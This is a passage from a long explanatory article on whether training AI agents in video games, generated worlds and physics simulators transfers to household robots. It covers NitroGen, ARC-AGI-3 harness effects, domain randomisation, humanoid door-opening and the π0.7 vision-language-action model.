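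This kind of practice would be slower and riskier for a robot clearing a table than for an AI playing a game, because it involves learning from failed attempts. The model that scores each attempt would also have to notice damage, such as a cracked glass.

### Worlds on demand

Commercial games provide a limited number of environments, but Genie 3, another Google DeepMind system, can generate new ones from a text description or an opening image. It is a world model, a neural network that predicts what the user will see after each action. A person or an agent can move through these environments in real time with a keyboard and mouse.

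SIMA 2 had trained only on games and research environments, but when the SIMA Team placed it in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds, it could often walk to the things it was told to find. The team then let it practise in generated city scenes, using the same method as in ASKA, and tested it in generated natural landscapes. Its scores also improved on most of the test tasks. Nearly all the tasks involved finding and approaching something, so the transfer was to new places.

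Generated worlds could let a household robot practise in far more kitchens than any company could build. Designers could also request a kitchen where a child reaches for a knife, and a language model might suggest dangers they had missed. It is much less certain what the robot would learn about handling objects. A physics simulator calculates forces from equations, but Genie 3 only generates images that look plausible. If a generated glass never slips, an agent that practises with it would not learn to grip harder. SIMA 2's navigation tests do not measure how common such errors are.

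### NitroGen

Recordings of people playing are expensive if a company has to pay the players. The internet has plenty of free gameplay video, but most of it does not show which buttons the player pressed. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used videos in which players display a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with each pressed button lit up. They located the controller in each video and trained a network to read the buttons and joysticks from it. On test recordings, the network identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames.

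After removing stretches with little action, the group had 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. It hid the controller picture so that the model could not read the actions from it, then trained the model to copy the recorded actions, a method called behaviour cloning. The resulting model, NitroGen, takes one image of the game and outputs the next 16 controller actions. It cannot follow instructions or make long plans.

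To test transfer, the group repeated the training with one game left out. It then trained the model further on that game and compared it with an identical model trained only on that game, using the same data and amount of computing. On a 3D action role-playing game with 30 hours of data, the pretrained model did 52% better in combat, 25% better in navigation, and 5% better on tasks specific to that game.

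These improvements are relative, so each is a percentage of the other model's success rate. To use hypothetical starting rates, if the model without pretraining won 25% of its fights, a 52% relative improvement would bring this to 38%, a gain of 13 percentage points. If it won 50%, the same improvement would bring it to 76%. A 5% relative improvement would raise 50% to only 52.5%.

The figure of "up to 52%" on unseen games is therefore for the best category in one game, after 30 hours of training on that game. Across categories, pretraining helped with things that many games share and did little for what was specific to the new one. Averaged over different amounts of data, the gain was 25% for the role-playing game, a genre common in the videos, and 10% for a game from a rarer genre.

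The test software also froze the game while NitroGen calculated its next actions. A robot can't freeze its surroundings, so if a child reaches for a knife, it has to calculate its response while the child is still moving.

### Games without instructions

SIMA 2 received instructions, and NitroGen's testers picked tasks where the opening screen made clear what to do. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a test in which the player has to find out both the rules and the goal.

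The foundation's developers made a collection of puzzle games, each with at least six levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable objects. To check that the games differed enough, the developers asked whether one program could solve two of them while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. People were able to solve all of the games. In robotics terms, each game is a new task with new objects.

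The score depends on how many actions the agent needs, and thinking between actions does not affect it. According to *VISTA* (2026), the agent earns full credit for a completed level if it needs as many actions as first-time human players, up to 115% if it needs fewer, and partial credit if it needs more. An unfinished level earns nothing. Blind trial and error therefore scores badly even when it eventually succeeds.

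When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, OpenAI's new language and vision model scored 62.7% on games that the foundation does not publish. The model used the standard harness, the software that passes each screen to the model and sends back its moves. With a different harness, the same model scored 99.9%.

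The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Under the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit its context window. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two features had tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

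Models can be compared fairly only on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised coverage, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol on that harness, but memory made a large difference. With the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than at maximum effort without the adapter.

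ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter. This shows that an AI system can cope with a new game without being given written rules.

But this is only weak evidence for training on many games. Astra learned from many kinds of data, and its score doesn't show how much of its skill came from games or from practice on similar puzzles. The test also leaves out most of what makes a kitchen difficult for a robot. The grid shows exact colours, nothing moves until the player acts, and the player can undo a mistake with one key press. The designers made the test turn-based because they wanted to test reasoning rather than perception.

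Even so, perception may account for part of the difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five of the games as short strings of text, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level without being given the rules. The text versions did not match the originals exactly, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. If the result holds more widely, a model may be able to figure out how an unfamiliar kitchen works but still misjudge where the glass is. Researchers have also tried a more direct test, letting Astra control a robot arm.

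### What game data has done for robots

Testing whether games help robots requires training two robot policies that differ only in whether they were first trained on game data. *D2E* ("desktop to embodied AI"; Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. The researchers used games because gameplay takes less labour to record than robot data. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in a month, whereas 50 people had taken a year to collect a robot dataset of similar size.

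The group trained a small vision-language model to predict key presses and mouse movements from 259 hours of these recordings. A second version also learned from about 1,000 hours of YouTube videos. The videos did not show the players' inputs, so another network inferred them from the images before and after each moment. The group then trained both versions, and the original model, which had no game training, on the same robot tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

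| Test | No game data | Recorded play | Recorded play and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, a simulated arm, all tasks | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
| LIBERO, long tasks only | 54.2 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| Meta-World, a simulated arm | 19.9 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| CANVAS, simulated navigation | 75.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |
| A real arm putting a cube in a box | 70 | 80 | 80 |

More than four-fifths of the gain on LIBERO came from the long tasks, so the recordings may have mostly helped the model carry out several steps in order. The YouTube data improved navigation but reduced the gain on LIBERO. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects requires precise examples, and inferred key presses are less precise than recorded ones.

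Only the last row involves a physical robot, and it is weak evidence. Each policy had 30 attempts, so the rise from 70% to 80% means 24 successes instead of 21. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much in nearly half of such comparisons. The robot had also trained on 208 demonstrations of the same task, with the cube starting from one of five positions, so nothing about the test was new to it.

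Another weakness is that the models with game data had more training in total. Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, point out the same problem in their own experiment. They used part of the D2E recordings but started from a model that already had robot training. Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 85.9% to 90.55% across 2,000 simulated attempts. The model improved on 24 tasks and got worse on 10, and some of the changes were large. It placed two mugs on their plates in 30 of 50 attempts, up from 14, but put soup and tomato sauce in a basket in only 24, down from 42.

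The best evidence so far comes from a humanoid and a game made for the purpose. *From Gameplay to Policy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality cooking game played with bare hands. The game records the position of each hand and object, and its rules determine when a step is complete. The researchers used ten hours of play to train a network to predict, from an image, where a hand should make contact with an object and where the hand should go next. They then gave these predictions to a robot policy as hints.

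The robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid with a camera in its head and a simple gripper. It learned each of three tasks (moving an object, pouring, and using a tool) from ten teleoperated demonstrations, in which a person controlled it remotely. It succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts without any game data and in 41 with hints from the game-trained network. A third version, which had the same network but no game training, succeeded in 28, so the extra network itself does not explain the gain. If the trained and untrained networks produced equally good policies, chance would produce a gap of 13 successes only about one time in fifty.

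The gain may shrink as robots get more data of their own. In simulation, game training added 10 points when the policy had five demonstrations per task, but only 4.3 points when it had 50. Game data therefore looks most useful for reducing the number of demonstrations a robot needs. The G1 trials varied little besides the objects' starting positions, so it is unclear whether game training would help the robot with an unfamiliar glass or in an unfamiliar kitchen.

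### Skills, representations and architecture

"Transfer from games to robots" can mean three things, with very different amounts of evidence behind them.

None of these experiments showed that a skill learned in a game, such as picking things up, transfers to a robot's hand. SIMA 2 outputs key presses and mouse movements, and its developers mention using these to control a real robot only as a possibility. Li and colleagues chose not to copy the players' hand movements because a gripper cannot reproduce them.

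Learned representations are the internal features a network uses to interpret what it sees. If these transfer from games to robots, the network still has to learn the robot's movements, but it needs fewer examples or performs better. D2E and the cooking game both support this, mostly in simulation, though the cooking game also helped on a real humanoid. The benefit seems to depend on how closely the game resembles the robot's task. Ten hours of playing the cooking game bare-handed gave clearer results on a real robot than hundreds of hours of keyboard play, although the two experiments used different robots and tasks.

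NitroGen carried an architecture, the design of a network before it has learned anything, from robots to games. Magne and colleagues took the architecture of GR00T N1, Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, removed the parts that handle language and the robot's joint positions, and trained it on games. The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to create universal AI agents for all worlds with NitroGen* reported the result as a first demonstration that robot models can serve as agents in many virtual worlds. It shows that one architecture can learn to produce both joint movements and button presses. But Magne and colleagues did not put the game-trained model into a robot, so NitroGen is not evidence that playing games helps a robot.

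### Harder and easier than a game

Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, has said that the real world is both harder and easier than video games. Picking up a glass shows one way it is harder. In a game, the player presses a button and the program handles the fingers, the weight and the friction. A robot has to handle all of these itself, in real time, and can't undo its mistakes. An agent trained in the game therefore learns when to pick up a glass, but almost nothing about how to do it physically.

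The physical world may be easier than games because it is more consistent. Every new game can change what the buttons do, how high the character jumps and what happens when two objects touch. This is partly why newcomers completed only a fifth of the Minecraft tasks, while most adults could clear a stranger's table at the first attempt. Gravity is the same in every home, a plate is nearly always for food, and a robot keeps the same arms from one kitchen to the next and can measure the position of its own joints. A household robot therefore needs to learn only one body and one set of physics, which gives its developers a reason to train it on a simulated copy of that body rather than on many games.

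## Training a humanoid in randomised simulation

A physics simulator is in effect a game that engineers build to resemble the world. It uses the laws of mechanics to calculate how a robot's body moves, so its rules are as fixed as those of chess. It also provides the exact state, a score, resets and easy practice, none of which are available at a real dinner table. AlphaZero played its matches in the same game it had practised, but a robot trained in a simulator has to stand on a real floor.

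Roboticists train a policy in simulation and then run it on a physical robot, a step they call sim-to-real transfer. Game-style learning has worked best on robots through this approach. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the de facto approach for legged robots, whose simulation-trained policies routinely work on the real machine. Self-play has little role here, since a robot learning to walk needs no opponent.

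### From thousands of copies to one robot

Training starts with many copies of the same simulated robot. *PhyGile* (2026), which trains a humanoid to follow recorded human movements, runs 8,192 of them at once. Each copy takes 24 steps before the program updates the policy. At 50 commands a second, a common rate for humanoids, the copies together complete more than an hour of practice per update.

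At every step the policy reads the angles and speeds of the joints and the tilt of the body, and outputs a target angle for each joint. A simple motor controller turns the target into a torque, or turning force, τ:

τ = k_p (q_target − q) − k_d q̇

Here q is the joint's current angle and q̇ is its speed. The first term pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the second slows it so it does not overshoot. The constants k_p and k_d set the strengths of the first and second terms.

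The program then scores the result. In motion tracking, it compares the robot with a recording of a person and gives a reward that shrinks as the error e grows, often exp(−e²/2σ²). If σ is 0.15 metres per second, the reward is 1 when the robot walks at the right speed, 0.61 when it is off by 0.15 metres per second, and 0.14 when it is off by 0.3. Other terms penalise falls and jerky movements. In *From Language to Locomotion* (2025), an attempt ends when the robot strays too far from the recording, with a limit that starts at 1.5 metres and tightens during training.

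An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. It also limits how much one update can change the policy, because a large change based on one batch of data could undo earlier learning. After several thousand updates, engineers copy the network onto the robot, where its weights normally stay fixed.

A policy trained in only one simulator could come to depend on that simulator's errors, much as the Pong agents came to depend on their opponent's paddle. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics and appearance during training so that the real world resembles one more variation. The table shows typical ranges for a humanoid. The range for motor strength comes from *ExtremControl* (2026) and the others from the *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026). *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion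 with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) gives most of the reasons.

| What varies | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Static friction coefficient | 0.3 to 1.6 | Floors differ in material |
| Mass of the torso | 1 kg lighter to 2 kg heavier | Real robots differ from the model |
| Motor strength | 80% to 120% | Motors deliver imperfect torque |
| Delay before an action takes effect | 0 to 2 steps | Signals take time to arrive |
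| Random pushes | Every 1 to 3 seconds | The robot has to practise recovering |

### A floor outside the range

Let ξ stand for one complete set of simulator settings, for example friction 0.7, a torso 1 kg too heavy, motors at 95% and a delay of one step. The program draws settings for the copies from a distribution p(ξ) that the engineers choose, and the policy has to maximise

J(π) = E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | π, ξ ] ]

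The inner average is the expected sum of discounted rewards in a world with settings ξ, the same quantity that a game-playing agent maximises. The outer average runs over all the worlds the program might draw.

Suppose the policy can choose between two gaits, which we give invented scores. A brisk gait scores 100 points, but slips and scores nothing if friction is below 0.35. A careful gait scores 90 and stays stable at friction as low as 0.2. If friction is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.3 to 1.6, the brisk gait slips in 0.05/1.3 of the simulated copies, or about 4%. It therefore averages about 96 points, more than the careful gait's 90, so training favours it.

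Now the robot steps onto oily kitchen tiles, where friction is 0.25. This is outside the training range, and the robot falls. It would also fall at 0.32, even though that is inside the range. A policy that does well on average can still fail every time on a small group of floors.

*Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) uses a lower range, from 0.2 to 0.6. With those values the brisk gait slips in 37.5% of the copies and averages 62.5 points, so the careful gait scores higher and the robot stays up on the oily tiles. On every dry floor, though, it scores 10 points less than it would with the brisk gait. A real policy has more than two gaits and may detect and correct a slip, but a range that covers worse floors still tends to produce a more cautious robot.

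*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the performance gap as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and on the robot. It points out that a simulator cannot be exact and does not need to be, since a policy can transfer if it is robust to the differences between simulation and reality. *DoorGym* (2019) provides an early example of the gap. A robot on a fixed base opened a door in 70% of simulated attempts and in 59 of 100 real ones, and the average time rose from 4.7 to 16.3 seconds.

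### Figure's balance controller

Figure, an American company that builds humanoids, carried out the largest training run of this kind described here. Its Helix 02 system has three layers. The top layer interprets the scene and the request. The middle layer turns camera images and touch into joint targets 200 times a second. The bottom layer, System 0, keeps the body balanced and sends motor commands 1,000 times a second.

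According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, System 0 learned to track more than 1,000 hours of human motion. It trained entirely in simulation, in over 200,000 parallel environments with extensive domain randomisation. The network has about 10 million parameters, far fewer than a language model, and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure also published a video in which the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher for four minutes, performing 61 actions without human help.

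All of this is the company's own account. The number of lines of code replaced gives some indication of how much engineering the learned controller saved, but it doesn't measure how often the robot falls, and Figure published no fall rate or count of attempts with it. The video shows that the layers can work together on one long task in a kitchen that Figure chose.

Tracking a broad library of human movements is also hard. *OmniXtreme* (2026) reports that accuracy tends to collapse as the library becomes more diverse, especially when real robots attempt fast movements. A household robot probably wouldn't need most of those fast movements.

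### Doors and tables

Better-documented results come from Tairan He's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Scalable Sim-to-Real Learning for General-Purpose Humanoid Skills* (2026). He argues that a generally capable humanoid requires human movement data, reusable controllers, methods for aligning the simulator with the robot, and vision-based policies, all built as one system. He does not think scaling up any one of these alone will be enough.

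One chapter covers DoorMan, which Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained to open doors from ordinary camera images. Learning from images by trial and error is slow, so the group split the work:

- A teacher policy learned by reinforcement learning with information that only a simulator can provide, such as the exact position of the handle and the forces on each part of the hand.
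- A student policy received only camera images and readings from the robot's own joints. It learned to output what the teacher would have done. The student also controlled the robot during this stage, so the teacher's corrections covered the student's own mistakes.
- The student then practised alone, mainly with a signal for success or failure. In simulation its success rate rose from 50–70% to 81–86%. It learned to keep the handle in view, which the teacher had never needed to do.

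Resets mattered as much here as they did for the three-fingered hand that Zhu and colleagues studied. Early attempts to grasp the handle often ended in collisions and penalties, so the teacher learned to avoid the handle. The group saved snapshots of attempts that had reached a later stage and started some new attempts from those snapshots. Without them, the teacher never learned the task.

The student's success rate depended heavily on how the simulated doors looked. With plain grey surfaces, it opened 5–20% of unseen simulated doors, depending on the type of door. Random solid colours and varied lighting raised this to 66–70%, and realistic materials raised it to 81–86%.

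DoorMan, controlling a Unitree G1 humanoid, succeeded on real doors 83% of the time. People who steered the same robot with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers succeeded 80% of the time if they had months of experience, and 60% if they had less than a day. DoorMan was also faster than both groups. The policy had trained on the same task, though not with these doors or surroundings, and each attempt began with the robot one metre from the door and roughly facing it. The operators could not feel how hard a door pushed back, as people can when they open one themselves, so the comparison does not show that the robot opens doors better than a person does.

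In VIRAL, which the other chapter covers, a G1 walks between two tables, puts down one object, picks up another and turns round. The robot succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive real attempts, or 92%. An operator with over 1,000 hours of practice succeeded every time, and one with about an hour succeeded 73% of the time. At VIRAL's success rate, and if failures are independent, a robot moving ten items from a table would finish without a failure about 41% of the time.

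Both systems needed far more human preparation than AlphaZero did. The reward for DoorMan's teacher had more than 30 terms, divided among six stages of opening a door. VIRAL's teacher started its attempts from moments in 200 demonstrations that people had recorded in the simulator, and without them its success rate stayed below 10%. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), which presents a rival approach, reports that DoorMan runs on a desktop computer beside the robot. To change DoorMan's behaviour, engineers have to rework the simulated doors, the rewards and the training.

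Another way to close the gap is to learn a correction to the robot's actions that makes up for the mismatch between simulator and hardware. *Learning Humanoid Control from Simulation to Real to Simulation* (2025), an earlier master's thesis by He, describes a method called ASAP that does this. It produced more agile and better coordinated movement than domain randomisation did.

### Generated living rooms

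A door-opening policy can only open doors. In *PROC4GEM*, Lin, Humplik and colleagues (2025) used simulation to teach a general-purpose model to move a robot. They randomly generated living rooms from thousands of pieces of furniture, with realistic physics and lighting. A teacher policy learned to make a four-legged robot push a trolley to a chosen object. The researchers then collected hundreds of thousands of successful runs and trained Google's Gemini to copy the teacher's actions, given camera images and a written description of the target. Gemini chose a direction and speed twice a second, and a separate controller moved the legs.

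The group tested the trained model on a real robot in a living room not used for training. Gemini could push the trolley to furniture it had never seen. When the target was behind the robot, it did much better than a smaller specialised model trained on the same runs. With a 1.5-metre-tall toy giraffe as the target, unlike anything in the simulated rooms, Gemini succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the specialised model in none. Gemini had learned to push in simulation, and it presumably recognised the giraffe from its earlier training on text and pictures.

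The robot, which was not a humanoid, was tested on a familiar task with new objects in a new place. The study also gives a reason for caution when using simulators to judge robots. In a simulated replica of the test room, the specialised model had scored 60% and Gemini 53%, which was the wrong order.

### Sports with real physics

Drone racing, table tennis and football keep a game's fixed rules and clear score but replace its simulated physics with real physics. They therefore test whether a machine can perceive and move fast enough, without requiring it to work out what its goal should be.

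Aljalbout and colleagues write that policies trained with the help of simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing. This is a favourable case, because a racing drone has one body, flies a known kind of course against the clock, and touches nothing but air if all goes well.

In August 2026, 666 teams brought 2,056 robots to the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. A robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. Its best time a year earlier had been 21.50 seconds, according to Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026). It also beat the men's world records over 400 and 1,500 metres, though its times are not official records because the robots ran in their own categories. Scott Walter, a robotics specialist quoted in Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026), credited the times mostly to mechanical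 optimisation for a single task, which makes them weak evidence for any method of training.

The relay was a better test of coordination. Only one team completed the race and reached the final, which it won in 4 minutes 11 seconds, averaging 63 seconds per 100 metres. That is seven times as long as Tiangong Ultra needed alone. A team member blamed the baton handovers, because large robots following preset paths could easily collide on a track 2.1 metres wide.

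AFP's report *Humanoids break records at Beijing Robot Games* (ARY News, 2026) describes runners that failed to start or collapsed after the starting gun, football goals that were hardly defended, and a boxer that folded over the ropes until people carried it away. The Business Times' *My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix* reports that robots also competed at making beds, serving drinks without spilling and tidying rooms. One humanoid stopped hanging up laundry to collect a parcel and then went back to it. This arranged interruption resembles household work more than a sprint does, though the organisers still decided in advance what could happen.

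### Why legs transfer better than hands

Small errors matter less in walking than in handling objects. If a robot's foot lands three centimetres off target, it is usually still on the floor, and the next step can correct the balance. A hand that misses by three centimetres may knock over the glass it was reaching for. *Dex-X* (2026), which trains a five-fingered hand in simulation, measured an average difference of 2.83 centimetres between the simulated and real paths of the wrist. It attributes this mainly to flexing in the arm, the placement of objects and the calibration of the camera. It also found that the fingers pressed at similar times and with similar patterns of force in simulation and in reality, so skills that depend on contact can transfer.

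Simulators are nevertheless weakest at modelling contact. Real materials deform, and a fingertip can alternate between sticking and slipping. To save computing time, most simulators treat a contact as a few points with a simple friction rule, or as a spring. That approximation can be good enough for a foot on a hard floor. But with a wet glass, an error in the contact model can make the learned grip too weak to hold it or strong enough to break it. *TDC* (2026) identifies this mismatch between simulated and real contact as the central difficulty in transferring force-dependent behaviour.

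The leg and hand motors differ too. Many modern humanoids have leg motors with little gearing, which engineers can model fairly well. The G1's hands use high gear ratios, so friction and slack in the gears had effects on the fingers that the simulator did not reproduce. In VIRAL, Xue and colleagues had to record the real fingers opening and closing and adjust the simulated ones until they matched. Legs can have similar problems. *AGILE* (2026), which transferred five humanoid tasks to hardware, lists motor models and contact among the main causes of failure during development.

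Cloth, liquids and food are even harder to simulate. A simulator can model rice, noodles or a shirt, but somebody has to tune each material until it behaves like the real thing. VIRAL gives the stiffness of every garment and the friction of particular oil stains as examples. For walking, engineers can cover most floors by randomising a few quantities, such as the terrain and the robot's mass. According to VIRAL, nobody has found an equivalent for manipulation.

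Some researchers doubt that the difference between walking and manipulation is permanent. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) agrees that simulation has transformed walking but not the handling of objects within the hand, and attributes this to limits in touch sensors and motor models. It considers simulation underrated for hands and tries to improve the models of both contact and motors. DoorMan also shows that some manipulation already transfers to real robots, at least with a large, rigid, hinged object.

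### Effects that the simulator leaves out

Widening a range helps only if the simulator models that quantity. Many simulators omit the battery, whose voltage drops under load and weakens the motors. Randomising motor strength may cover this by accident, because a robot with a low battery resembles one with weak motors. The effects of wear and heat may also resemble a mixture of settings that the policy was trained on.

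Most robot simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, so varying a glass's friction or weight cannot reproduce a cracked glass breaking. Engineers could add breakable glasses, but they would have to think of them first, which is McCarthy's qualification problem again.

Simulated people are another weak point. They usually follow set movement patterns with a few basic reactions, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit these. If simulated children always step back when the robot approaches, the robot may learn to keep going and rely on them to move, but a real child reaching for a knife may not move at all.

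In the VIRAL paper, Xue and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can simulate an event they have not imagined, and give the example of a pet interfering with a chore. They expect simulation to remain important for testing robots and for teaching skills used in a limited range of situations, but not to produce a general-purpose household humanoid in the near future. For a particular chore, they write, a few days of good teleoperation data can often beat months of work on a simulator, because the operator's movements already show how to do the chore well.

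## Robot models trained on human and robot data

When an operator steers a robot's gripper around a wet glass and lifts it, the recording shows how to do a task that simulators handle badly. Behaviour cloning, the method behind the game-playing model NitroGen, trains a policy to copy such recordings directly, so developers don't have to write rules for the kitchen or define a score for a clean table.

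Copying works better if the policy can already recognise objects such as a glass. Developers therefore often start with a language and vision model trained on text and pictures from the web, and train it further on robot recordings until it outputs movements. This produces a vision-language-action model, the most common type of robot foundation model. Physical Intelligence released one called π0.7 in April 2026. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes how the model works and how it performed on unfamiliar tasks.

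### From camera images to movement

Suppose π0.7 controls a two-armed robot at the dinner table. The model receives images from up to four cameras: one facing forward, one on each wrist and sometimes one facing backward. Each camera can also supply up to six frames from the past few seconds, which helps the model keep track of what it has just done. The other inputs are the positions of the robot's joints and a prompt.

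The model has about 5 billion parameters. About 4 billion are in its backbone, which the company took from Google's Gemma 3, a language and vision model. The backbone processes the images, the joint positions and the prompt. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, the action expert, takes the backbone's internal features as input and produces a chunk of 50 movement commands. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new chunk, which the model has predicted from newer images.

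A prediction takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, and the robot keeps moving meanwhile. If a child reaches for the knife just after the cameras supply their images, the robot may take a little over half a second to start reacting.

In training, the model sees recordings and adjusts its weights θ to maximise

E_D [ log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−k:t}, C_t) ]

Here a_{t:t+H} is the chunk of actions that follows time t in a recording, o_{t−k:t} is what the robot observed just before, C_t is the prompt, and E_D is the average over the dataset D. The model scores well if it assigns high probability to the recorded movements. The formula contains no reward, so it penalizes a grip that breaks the glass only to the extent that the grip differs from the recorded one.

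### Why the model does not average its examples

People do the same chore in different ways. If a glass stands in the robot's path, half the operators might steer to the left of it (−1) and half to the right (+1). A network trained to minimise its average squared error would then output the mean, 0, and drive the gripper into the glass.

Flow matching, the method that π0.7's action expert uses, avoids this by learning to turn random numbers into a plausible movement. In its common form, the training program takes a recorded action a and a random number z, and mixes them:

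x_s = (1 − s)·z + s·a

The number s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded action). The network receives the mixture x_s and is trained to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. For example, if z is 0.4, a is 1 (the operator went right) and s is 0.5, the mixture is 0.7 and the correct prediction is 0.6. A real chunk contains 50 commands for many joints, so the network predicts hundreds of numbers at once.

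When the robot is running, the network starts with new random numbers and moves them in the predicted direction in five small steps. In the glass example, a positive starting number ends up near +1 and a negative one near −1, so the robot goes round one side of the glass or the other.

Physical Intelligence also keeps the action expert's training from altering the backbone. The backbone learns from the same recordings, but with each movement converted into a sequence of discrete symbols, because training this way is more stable.

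### The prompt

A model that copies everything will copy mistakes too. Most developers deal with this by throwing out poor recordings. Ai and colleagues instead kept failed attempts, clumsy demonstrations and runs by earlier models, including some that had practised by reinforcement learning on real robots, and used the prompt to mark what each recording was worth. A prompt for peeling vegetables can contain several kinds of information besides the name of the task:

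- Subtask text gives the next step, such as picking up the peeler. A second model with the same design can write this text, or a person can supply it.
- Quality labels give the length of the recording, a score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that stretch. In use, the engineers always ask for a score of 5, no mistakes, and a faster pace than most of the recordings show.
- Subgoal images show what the cameras should see a few seconds later. An image generator with 14 billion parameters draws them from the current view and the subtask text. "Open the fridge door" does not specify where to grip the handle, but a picture can. The generator makes a new set whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed.

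The training program leaves out parts of the prompt at random, so the model can also work without them.

To test the labels, the group sorted its laundry recordings by quality and speed and trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Models trained without labels could get worse as poorer recordings were added, while those trained with labels kept improving. This matters for the cost of data, because a company that can train on its robots' failures gets useful data from every hour they run.

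### New tasks and an unfamiliar robot

π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks that its training data covered. These included folding laundry, making espresso and building cardboard boxes, where it matched earlier models that the company had tuned for one task each. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60–80% for unseen tasks, and for familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them.

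The laundry test belongs to the second group. The company had collected its folding data mostly on small, light two-armed robots. It then tested whether π0.7 could fold a T-shirt with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier, and for which it had no laundry recordings. The shirt, table and task were familiar. Only the robot's body was new, and the four levels do not cover that kind of novelty. With subgoal images, the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts and earned 85.6% of the available points on average. Operators of the small robots often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms.

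For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by remote control. They had an average of 375 hours of practice, but none had folded a shirt with these arms, and they got no warm-up. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and earned 90.9% of the points. Each made three attempts, so chance could shift their success rate by about 14 percentage points either way. (The total must have differed slightly from 30 attempts, because 80.6% of 30 is not a whole number.) The result rules out a large gap between the model and the operators on a first attempt, but people would presumably improve on their second and third day.

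Using the air fryer was a new task for the robot. Asking it to cook a sweet potato did not work, so a person used only words to coach it through each step: grasp the handle, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in, and close the air fryer. With this coaching, π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models, which mostly failed to follow it, and the subgoal images improved its performance further.

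Ai and colleagues report results on the air fryer task as average progress, with one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. This average doesn't measure how often the robot completed all four steps. A hypothetical average of 75% could mean that the robot completed three-quarters of its attempts and scored nothing on the rest, or that it stopped one step short every time. The scoring also left out setting the temperature and the timer.

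Breaking the task into steps and timing them was an important part of the work, and the coach did it. The group then used the coaching sessions to train the model that writes subtask text, after which the robot loaded the air fryer without a coach about as well as it had with one. A new appliance therefore required some spoken lessons instead of new teleoperated demonstrations, but somebody still had to know how the appliance worked and sit with the robot while it learned.

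Another test resembles the CoinRun problem. In the company's recordings, food always went from the fridge to the microwave. A model that had only learned this pattern would not follow an instruction to move food from the microwave to the fridge. Earlier models struggled with such reversals. π0.7 could follow the instruction, but it needed the subgoal images for this task. It also followed most instructions, in sequences of three to six steps, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data.

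Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is too large for them to be sure how new the new tasks were, and that similar appliances appeared in human videos and outside datasets. They suspect that the model may mostly be recombining pieces of what it has seen. They also trained one version without the most varied fifth of the robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse than the second on unseen short tasks, which suggests that the variety of the data matters more than its volume.

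Recombination may be enough for most household chores, which consist of familiar pieces. It offers less protection when the right response is missing from the data, as with the child and the knife. The company's robots were arms on fixed or wheeled bases, with simple two-fingered grippers. A humanoid also has to keep its balance while doing the same tasks.

### How small errors grow

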